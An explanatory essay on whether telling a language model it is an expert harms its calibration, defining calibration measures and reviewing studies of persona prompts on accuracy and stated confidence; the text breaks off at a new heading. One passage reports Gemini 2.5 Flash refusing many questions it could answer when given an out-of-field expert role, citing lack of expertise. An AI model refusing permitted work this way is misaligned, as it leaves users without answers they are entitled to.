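# Does telling a language model it is an expert damage its calibration?

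## What is calibration, and how good is it before any role is assigned?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies train the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, users can ask the model to play a character as easily as they can ask for a summary. They often ask for an expert, opening the prompt with "You are a world-class expert in..." in the hope of a better answer.

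Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, whereas accuracy is only how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. A person who cannot check an answer has little to go on besides the model's apparent confidence, so a role that made the model sound surer without making it right more often could leave that person worse informed. Whether it would, and by how much, depends on how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy before anyone added the role.

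### What an expert role looks like

A typical prompt with an expert role might run:

> You are a world-class physicist with decades of research experience. Answer the question below, then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is correct.

Only the first sentence is the role. Chat models take in text as separate messages, and the role can go in either the system message or the user message. The system message comes first and is usually written by the application's developer. It holds standing instructions for the whole conversation, so a role placed there applies to every question that follows. The user message contains the person's own request, and a role placed there appears right next to the question.

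Assigning an expert role can take a change of only a few words. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) began each system message with "You are a helpful assistant", then described the answer format, and put the question in the user message. A researcher could test an expert role by replacing only those five words and using the original prompt as the baseline. Strictly speaking, this baseline still assigns a role, though a bland one, because it tells the model it is a "helpful assistant".

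### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

In symbols, a model is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses weather forecasts to explain calibration. It should rain on roughly 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A single dry day doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, because calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. It is also separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

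Few tests contain enough answers at any one exact level of confidence to check the definition directly. Researchers instead sort answers into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by how many answers it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

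Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. A perfect score is zero.

Pavlovic gives an example with nine predictions in five bins, two of them empty. The top bin holds three predictions with a mean confidence of about 87%. Two of the three are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points. The next bin holds four predictions with a gap of about 6 points, and the last holds two with a gap of 4.5. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions and adding the results gives an ECE of 0.104. Sorting the same predictions into ten bins raises the ECE to 0.18, or to 0.24 if the one prediction at exactly 70% is placed on the other side of its bin boundary. Nine predictions is an extreme case, but published studies use anywhere from five to fifteen bins, so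 small differences between their ECE figures mean little.

ECE has another weakness. A model can bring it to zero by stating its overall accuracy on every question, which is honest on average and useless for telling answers apart. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a flat 50% on everything scores 0.25. The Brier score is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule: on average, the best score comes from stating the true probability of being right, so neither bluster nor false modesty pays.

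Neither measure isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. An expert role could therefore, in principle, severely damage a model's calibration without affecting its discrimination.

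Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a model with good discrimination but poor calibration. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the mean stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Its AUROC, however, was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician could not have taken the probabilities at face value but could have used them to decide which problems to try first. The 51-point gap probably overstates how overconfident the model is in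 general, because choosing problems by the model's own high ratings favors those it overestimated.

"Overconfidence" has more than one meaning. For language models it usually means average confidence minus accuracy, and that is the meaning here unless another is named. Psychologists, following Don Moore and Paul Healy, distinguish three kinds. Overestimation is an inflated view of one's own performance, as when a student expects 90 right answers and gets 70. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people. Overprecision is too much certainty about where the truth lies, as when a person gives ranges meant to contain the true value nine times in ten and they contain it five times in ten. Michael and colleagues point out that a question such as "how sure are you that this answer is correct?" cannot be used to separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of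 an answer is the same as overestimating the chance of being right. Most measurements on language models use that kind of question. The phrase "world-class expert" is a claim about placement, since it ranks the model against people and gives no information about the answer to any particular question.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers have to choose how to measure a language model's confidence, and different measures give different results.

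The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to request it in the prompt. The number or phrase the model gives is its stated confidence. Confidence can also be inferred from unprompted hedging in the answer, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a separate model to score how uncertain each answer sounded.

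Token-probability confidence comes from the machinery underneath. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For an answer made of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps, each of which also depends on the prompt:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

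A model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the $n$-th root of this product, where $n$ is the number of tokens. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the chosen letter.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs give the same answer, the confidence is 90%. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, and the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, but it takes ten runs instead of one.

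These readings often disagree. Tao and colleagues compared the first three on 80 models, using a hard multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro. Scores drawn from hedging were better calibrated and discriminated better than either stated numbers or token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could obtain token probabilities for only three of their models (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1). For those models, stated numbers usually had slightly lower calibration error than token probabilities, which tended to be higher. They also found a problem with using token probabilities when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, so its token probability measures little more than consistency with the previous sentence.

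Agreement among samples is not always better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.851, while agreement among ten samples had an ECE of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.749. For the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.075 compared with 0.117 for stated confidence.

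A finding that an expert role "raises confidence" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of confidence measured, because a role might change the number a model writes down and barely change its token probabilities. Models also tend to round the numbers they write, much as people do. On one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, so a small shift in confidence may appear as a jump from 85 to 90 or not appear at all.

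### Why the same rise can harm one model and help another

If a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and states 80% confidence every time, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 percentage points. The squared error is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ for each right answer and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for each wrong one, so the Brier score, which is the average squared error, is $0.7 \times 0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.64 = 0.22$.

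If an expert role raised the model's stated confidence to 88% without changing any of its answers, that confidence would become less reliable. The gap between confidence and accuracy would widen to 18 points, and the Brier score would rise to about 0.242.

Suppose instead that the model had started at 60% confidence, 10 points below its accuracy. With the same role and the same answers, the 8-point rise would have improved its calibration by bringing its confidence to 68%, only 2 points below its accuracy. The Brier score would have fallen from 0.22 to about 0.210.

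A little algebra gives the general rule. When every answer carries the same confidence $c$ and the accuracy is $a$,

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

The first term, 0.21 in the example, depends only on accuracy. Confidence matters only through the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If a role raises confidence by $d$ and leaves accuracy unchanged, it narrows this gap only when the model began underconfident by more than $d/2$. For an 8-point rise, the threshold is 4 points. If a model with 70% accuracy starts at 68% confidence, the rise takes it to 76%, and the gap grows from 2 points to 6.

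Real models vary their confidence from question to question, so confidence has to be compared with accuracy separately for each group of answers. The same increase in confidence can improve calibration on answers where the model was underconfident and worsen it where the model was already overconfident. To tell how an expert role affects calibration, we therefore need to know how well calibrated the model was beforehand as well as how much its confidence rose.

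### Where current models start

The most careful baseline comes from a study by Michael and colleagues, who preregistered their analyses (committed to them in advance). They gave 11 models six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading passages from the SAT, logic puzzles from the LSAT (the American law school entrance test), ready-made answers of which about half were false, and a new test about lifespans. For most multiple-choice questions, the models assigned a probability to every option. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

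That 9-point average includes large errors in both directions. On the LSAT puzzles, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86%, but it got only 36% right. On the SAT passages, the stated confidence of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, was 76%, but it got 98% right. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Which questions are hard depends on the model. The LSAT puzzles were hard for GPT-4o but easy for o3, which got 97% right with a stated confidence of only 82%.

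The lifespan test, LifeEval, isolates difficulty more cleanly because difficulty can vary while the kind of question stays the same. Each model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Actuarial tables supply the real probability. At the 1-year margin, the models stated 34% on average, when the true probability was under 10%. At 20 years, they stated about 81%, when it was 92%. Michael and colleagues attribute this to noise in how confidence tracks accuracy, which makes confidence fall more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. Reasoning models adjusted much better than chat models, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and true probability, against 0.48 for chat models. Some of the reasoning models had plainly memorised the actuarial tables, but the hard-easy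 effect remained when the researchers excluded every answer that showed signs of memorisation.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include such results, which showed that training on human feedback made calibration worse. For newer models, the evidence comes from scattered outside tests.

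Some of these tests are encouraging. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and was underconfident on all four types of question. Its Brier score, 0.103, was about the same as that of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst ECE of the 15 models, 0.344, even though it was one of Google's more recent models in the test. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), 19 language models labelled texts and stated their confidence. The three best calibrated were Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, with median ECEs between 0.066 and 0.075. The other 16 all had median ECEs above 0.157.

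Models are overconfident again when questions turn to obscure facts. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 language groups, written using native sources. When models stated more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20 to 50% of the time. The reported ECEs range from 0.341, for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, to 0.682, for Qwen3-Next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model on the benchmark, had an ECE of 0.391 and an overall accuracy of 68%. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because a model that is right 68% of the time can be overconfident by at most 32 points on average. The calibration test may have used a different set of answers. The high ECEs also partly reflect how the questions were chosen, since the researchers tested candidates on three models and sent those that were too easy back for review. But users do ask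 obscure questions, and they get no warning when they do.

The newest models differ from one another even on a single task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports how well models could name the author of a piece of writing, and how sure they said they were. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models only 41 questions about financial documents. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the gap reported for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably too large. The table shows figures from both papers alongside some from Michael and colleagues and Khaitan and colleagues.

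| Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Naming a text's author | 17.5% | 27.0% | −9.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming a text's author | 13.9% | 10.9% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Naming a text's author | 23.0% | 16.7% | +6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming a text's author | 43% | 5% | +38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions on financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 |
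| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures (forecast before trying) | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | SAT reading passages | 75.6% | 97.7% | −22.1 |
| GPT-4o | LSAT logic puzzles | 85.6% | 36.1% | +49.5 |

Difficulty does not explain all of this. Fable 5.2 fails to name a text's author nearly three times in four, yet it is underconfident on that task. DeepSeek's model is overconfident by 38 points on the same texts.

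As an illustration, if each model's stated confidence rose from these starting points by the 8 points in the worked example, Fable 5.2 would end up within 2 points of its accuracy on the authorship task. Gemini 4 Carbon's gap would more than double, from about 6 points to 14. GPT-5.6 Sol could not rise by 8 points because its stated confidence on the document questions is already 98.5%. An experimenter who gave that model an expert role might well see no change in stated confidence, possibly just because it was already so close to 100%.

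## Does an expert role make answers more accurate?

If an expert role raised a model's accuracy by 8 points, it would justify 8 points of extra confidence. It is easier to overlook the opposite case, in which a role lowers accuracy and the model goes on stating the same confidence as before. Rearranging the Brier formula for a model that gives every answer the same confidence $c$ shows the cost:

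$$a(1-a) + (c-a)^2 = c^2 - (2c-1)\,a$$

At 80% confidence, each point of accuracy lost adds 0.006 to the Brier score. The model in the earlier example, with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, had a score of 0.22. If a role cut its accuracy to 66%, the score would rise to 0.244, slightly worse than the 0.242 it reached when its confidence rose by 8 points. We therefore can't tell much from a change in confidence without knowing how accuracy changed.

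### Judged quality and correct answers

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made an influential early claim for expert roles. GPT-3.5 wrote a tailored expert identity for each of 52,000 instructions, then answered the instruction in that identity. For "Describe the structure of an atom", the identity was a paragraph describing a physicist who specialised in atomic structure. GPT-4 judged the answers to a sample of 500 instructions, preferring the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23% of the time.

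The judge had no answer key and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The expert answers averaged 138 words and the ordinary ones 108, so the expert answers could have scored higher for their detail without being more accurate. When the prompt had only a generic line asking the model to imagine it was an expert in the field, answers averaged 109 words, which suggests the extra length came from the detailed description of the expert and not from the word "expert".

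Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a preference for longer answers can hide a loss of accuracy in the small model Mistral-7B. When Mistral graded its own answers, it rated those it wrote as a mathematician above its ordinary ones in 68 of 100 comparisons. But when a larger model graded Mistral's answers to a standard set of maths questions, the same role lowered the score from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10. Asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without the role, but with it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

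Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested expert prompting on questions with known answers. Because many benchmark items contain errors, they picked 750 questions by hand from five reasoning benchmarks. They gave these to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The average gain was about 1%, with a p-value of 0.21, meaning that if the role had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in five. The result shows that better-liked answers need not be more often correct, though it doesn't show that GPT-4's preference was wrong, since the questions, models and measure were all different.

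Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tried 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on open models from four families, using 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Again, no role did significantly better than leaving the role out, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than those that didn't.

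Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy substantially, but their methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than picking at random. With 162 slightly different attempts at every question, at least one will usually be right, so the gain doesn't show that a user could find the right role beforehand.

### The Wharton tests of "world-class" experts

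The most direct test of the "world-class expert" prompt is *Playing Pretend*, a study from the Wharton business school (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of hard questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% right, and skilled non-experts with web access get 34%. The second was 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, with ten options each. The researchers ran every question 25 times under each prompt because a model often answers the same hard question differently each time.

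Eight of the prompts told the model it was a "world-class expert" in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, maths, economics or history. Three others gave it the role of someone who knows little: a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points, and the researchers attributed it to a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, five expert roles gave Gemini 2.0 Flash modest gains, including 8.9 points for the engineer role. No expert role significantly helped any of the other five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nine comparisons with the baseline were significantly worse.

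These results are stronger evidence against large, general gains than against small ones. The uncertainty interval for the engineer's 8.9-point gain ran from 3.3 to 14.8 points. With intervals that wide, the study could easily have missed a true gain of two or three points in any one model.

Matching the expert to the question didn't help either. Basil and colleagues compared experts in the question's own field with experts in an adjacent field (a mathematician for a physics question) and an unrelated one (an economist). None of these roles significantly beat the baseline on GPQA Diamond. When its role was from outside the question's field, Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer, in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. It answered the same questions without the role, so the refusals came from the role rather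 than from a lack of knowledge.

The low-knowledge roles often lowered accuracy. All three lowered it for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role lowered it for four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication. It is evidently easier to make a model perform below its ability than above it. But even the downward effect depends on the wording. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) told 42 models to act as lower-, medium- or higher-proficiency takers of an English test. Those plain labels did not reliably produce matching levels of performance.

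The Wharton study's baseline already included a role. Its standard system prompt was "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly," so the study measured what "world-class expert" adds to that description. If any praise were enough to get a model's best answers, this comparison would not show the benefit. But Zheng and colleagues used a control prompt containing only the question, and they found no benefit from adding a role.

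### Recalling facts and following a style

Hu and colleagues at the University of Southern California found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a minimal role such as "You are a mathematician" and 66.3% with a detailed description of about 150 tokens.

They attribute the loss to how companies train models. A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, adopt a tone, keep to a format and refuse harmful requests. They argue that a role strengthens the behaviour from later training and interferes with recall of facts from pretraining. If so, expert roles should improve results on tasks that depend on style and worsen them on tasks that depend on recall.

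This account only partly fits their scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that another model grades from 1 to 10. Expert roles raised the scores for extracting information (by 0.65 points), explaining science (0.60) and reasoning (0.40), as well as for writing and role-play. They lowered the scores for coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and maths (0.10). Each category has only ten questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. The account also has to treat reasoning as a matter of style and maths as a matter of recall, which is hard to justify. Still, the distinction between style and recall would explain why GPT-4 preferred expert answers in 2023 while tests with answer keys showed almost no gain.

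The loss on MMLU also varied widely between models. The table shows the five models that Hu and colleagues reported individually, each given the detailed role meant to match the subject. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B are reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with a matched role | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | −1.4 |
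| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | −2.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | −18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | −22.1 |

Some of these losses have little to do with expertise. MMLU's questions fall into four areas, and the researchers had no matching expert for two of them (social sciences and "other"), so they used a description of "a highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" instead. All of Qwen2.5-7B's loss came from those two areas, and its scores didn't change in science and humanities, where it had an expert role.

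With a long role description, Llama-3.1-8B's score in social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only become worse at recalling facts would not do worse than guessing. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token instead of letting the models write out an answer, and the long description may have upset those probabilities without erasing any knowledge. The stand-in text can't be the only cause, because Llama also lost about 14 points in both science and humanities with genuine expert roles. On this evidence, a long role can badly disturb a small model, but it is too broad to conclude that expert roles damage knowledge.

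### Where roles do seem to help

The results are more favorable when the expert role is tailored to each question. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths. They used fixed roles, such as "an expert in biology", and roles that another model wrote after reading the question, at three levels of detail. For a question about two colliding carts, the role might be an expert in physics, in classical mechanics or in elastic collisions.

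Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with roles at the middle level of detail, which improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. The worst was Gemma-2-27B with the narrowest expert roles, which got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Across all models, the narrower tailored roles gave a significant average gain, while fixed roles did not.

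A tailored role includes information about the question as well as a claim of expertise. "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies the area of physics involved. One sample role for a reading task described an expert in applying information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is practically an instruction for doing the task. The gain may have come from those hints, which a user doesn't supply by writing "world-class expert" before every question.

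Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models details that should make no difference, such as a name or a favorite color. Some of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure is for the worst name or color on a task, so it overstates the typical effect, but it shows that a few irrelevant words can change a score substantially. A small gain from an expert role needs to be compared with the effect of irrelevant additions to the prompt.

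The same caution applies to *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026). A "Professor" role raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 12.8 points, but all ten roles tested raised it by at least 8.1 points, so most of the benefit came from having any role at all. A model with Africa-specific training lost five to six points under every role.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found by far the largest gains. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, they tested 20 models on seven benchmarks with prompts that combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. On a set of algebra problems, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 23.2% with the step-by-step instruction alone to 67.3% with the role added.

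The starting score of 23.2% is suspicious because it is barely better than guessing among five options, yet the same model got 85% right on school arithmetic problems with the same instruction. The automatic grader, which searched the output for an answer letter, was probably misreading many of the model's algebra answers. Gemma's score on an elementary science test was just as unstable. It was 85.4% with the plain question, 32.8% with the step-by-step instruction, and 51.4% with both the instruction and the role.

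Khan and colleagues also reported only the best role and position for each model and benchmark. For most of the open models, they tried two predefined roles in three positions, which gave six role prompts to compare with two baselines. If the eight prompts' scores differed only by luck, a role prompt would score highest 75% of the time. The best role prompt beat both baselines in about two-thirds of cases. The researchers ran no significance tests, and they advise against reading much into the smaller gains.

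In a test of whether the word "expert" mattered, replacing it with "amateur" lowered accuracy in all 18 comparisons, usually by a few points. This agrees with the Wharton results on low-knowledge roles, but the comparison is biased because it started from the best-scoring prompt, and almost any change would tend to lower the score.

### Model size, prompt length and placement

Model size does not explain why the studies disagree. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles significantly affected either Qwen2.5-7B or the ten-times-larger Qwen2.5-72B, while more roles harmed Llama-3-70B than the smaller Llama-3 model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that size did not significantly change the effect of fixed expert roles, although larger models gained more from tailored ones. The losses that Hu and colleagues saw in small models therefore need another explanation, especially as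 Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy in their MMLU test but not in Zheng's.

The tests with answer keys in 2023 and 2024 found little benefit from expert roles even for the models of that time, though newer models might benefit from them less. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected roles to help when language models first appeared, "but it matters less today".

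In the most recent test, reported in *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) put 4,488 science questions to Gemini 3.8 Flash under five system prompts. One was "You are a helpful assistant", and another was a one-sentence role, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician." The third was a full professional profile, typically about 2,500 words long, with advice on methods, tools and common mistakes. The other two were a profile from an unrelated profession and a general guide to scientific rigor.

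On average, the full profile scored 0.6 points below the helpful-assistant baseline, with an interval from −1.5 to +0.2. It scored 0.5 points below the one-sentence role, so that role was within about 0.1 points of the baseline. Kassis works for the company that produced the profiles and so had reason to hope they would score higher.

These figures are also evidence against prompt length as a general explanation. The typical profile is around 30 times as long as the longest roles that Hu and colleagues used, but the loss was about a tenth as large. The rigor guide is about as long as a profile, and it scored 0.3 points above the baseline. An unrelated profession did no worse than the right one, so the refusals that Basil and colleagues saw in Gemini 2.5 Flash evidently did not recur often enough to affect the scores.

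A long profile can still lower accuracy when a model's time and tokens are limited. In a separate test, Kassis gave the model 60 bioinformatics problems to solve with software tools under such limits. It solved 46.7% with the full profile and 56.7% without it. The software sent the profile again at every step, so the model ran out of tokens more often. Among the attempts in the first run that finished within the limits, the success rate was 87.9% with the profile and 87.8% without it.

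The role's placement matters for some models, but no position is reliably best. Hu and colleagues found that moving a role between the system message and the user message made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral but more for Llama. Khan and colleagues compared putting the role before the question, after it and split around it. Putting it before the question worked best on algebra, while splitting it worked best on school arithmetic. Basil and colleagues added the role to the question and kept the system message fixed, while Kassis put the role in the system message. These two tests are the closest to ordinary use, and neither found a general gain.

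## Does an expert role raise the confidence a model states?

Expert roles rarely change accuracy by much, so their effect on calibration depends mostly on how they change confidence. The model in the earlier example, which states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time, would become worse calibrated if its confidence rose at all. But the evidence that expert roles cause such a rise is weaker than it first appears. Models predict higher scores for experts than for laypeople, and praising a model slightly raises its stated confidence. However, the main experiment on expert roles did not measure the stated confidence of models in those roles.

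### Experts, laymen and randomly chosen people

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted work by Don Moore and Paul Healy in which people took quizzes and estimated their own scores and other people's. They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, and the hardest came from GPQA.

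Each model did two separate tasks with the questions, in batches of ten. In one task it answered the questions, and in the other, without answering them, it estimated how many of the same ten it could get right, from 0 to 10. An estimate of seven counted as 70% confidence. The researchers separated the tasks because this reduced overconfidence on hard questions.

They then repeated both jobs with three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman and a "randomly chosen person". All three models gave higher estimates for the expert than for themselves, and lower ones for the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also gave low estimates for the randomly chosen person, while Claude's were close to its estimates for itself. Accuracy stayed about the same across the roles. The paper plots these shifts but doesn't tabulate them, so it is better evidence of their direction than of their size.

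To compare a role with the model's view of itself, Xu and colleagues calculated

$$\text{score} = (\text{conf}_{\text{role}} - \text{acc}_{\text{role}}) - (\text{conf}_{\text{self}} - \text{acc}_{\text{self}})$$

where conf is the estimated share of correct answers and acc is the actual share. On the GPQA chemistry questions, GPT-4o estimated 51% for itself and got 38% right, a gap of 13 points. Suppose it had estimated 70% for an expert and still got 38% right in that role. The gap would have been 32 points and the score 19. When accuracy is the same in both conditions, the two accuracy terms cancel, and the score is just the difference between the two estimates.

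This comparison has a problem. The prompts in the paper's appendix show that the model estimated someone else's score instead of reporting its own confidence. When the model answered the questions, the prompt assigned it the role with the words "You are a", followed by the role. But when it estimated the score, the prompt began, for example, "A is an expert in physics" and asked how many questions A could answer correctly.

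Xu and colleagues conclude that expert personas can easily manipulate models into inflated confidence. Their prompts support a narrower conclusion, that models predict experts will do well and laymen will do badly. A model that predicts this might well raise its estimate of its own score when told it is an expert, but the experiment did not test this.

The high estimates for experts may have been reasonable if they described real experts. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% of GPQA questions right, so six or seven out of ten would have been a good prediction for them. GPT-4o got 41% right in physics and 38% in chemistry. The estimate would still have counted as overconfidence, because the score compared it with the accuracy of GPT-4o playing an expert.

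The paper calls a positive score "overplacement" of the expert, but in psychologists' usual sense the model has *underplaced* itself, by ranking itself too far below the expert. Moore and Healy's measure subtracts the other person's overestimation from one's own, whereas the formula above does the reverse.

### How much the request itself matters

The wording also changed between the two estimates. For its own score, the model had to say how many questions "you can answer correctly", while for the role it had to consider A's ability first. Such differences can affect stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested seven ways of requesting confidence, which varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10) and the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"), among other things. In one set of results, stated confidence scored 0.986 for stability when other parts of the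 prompt varied, but 0.913 when the request for confidence did. The change in wording could therefore affect the comparison between the expert and the model itself, but not the comparison between expert and layman, which used the same template for both.

The number of questions in a batch also affected the model's stated confidence. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o five questions at a time instead of ten, its estimate of its own accuracy rose from 88% to 96% on college physics and from 51% to 60% on GPQA chemistry. Its actual accuracy in both subjects changed by no more than about two points. These rises are as large as the 8-point rise in the worked example, though no role was involved. Estimates for high school physics and chemistry rose by about as much, the estimate for GPQA biology fell by about four points, and the other four estimates barely changed. A role effect would have to be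 compared with this variation, which is difficult without a table of role effects.

Estimating a score for a whole batch also differs from typical use, where the model attaches a confidence to each answer. On 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% when it answered and rated its answer together, and 25% when it estimated its score without answering. Its accuracy was 31% in the first case and 36% in the second. An expert role could therefore raise confidence by at most 13 points in the first case and 75 in the second. A batch estimate also can't measure discrimination, because it doesn't show which of the ten answers the model is less sure of.

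### Roles that address the model as "you"

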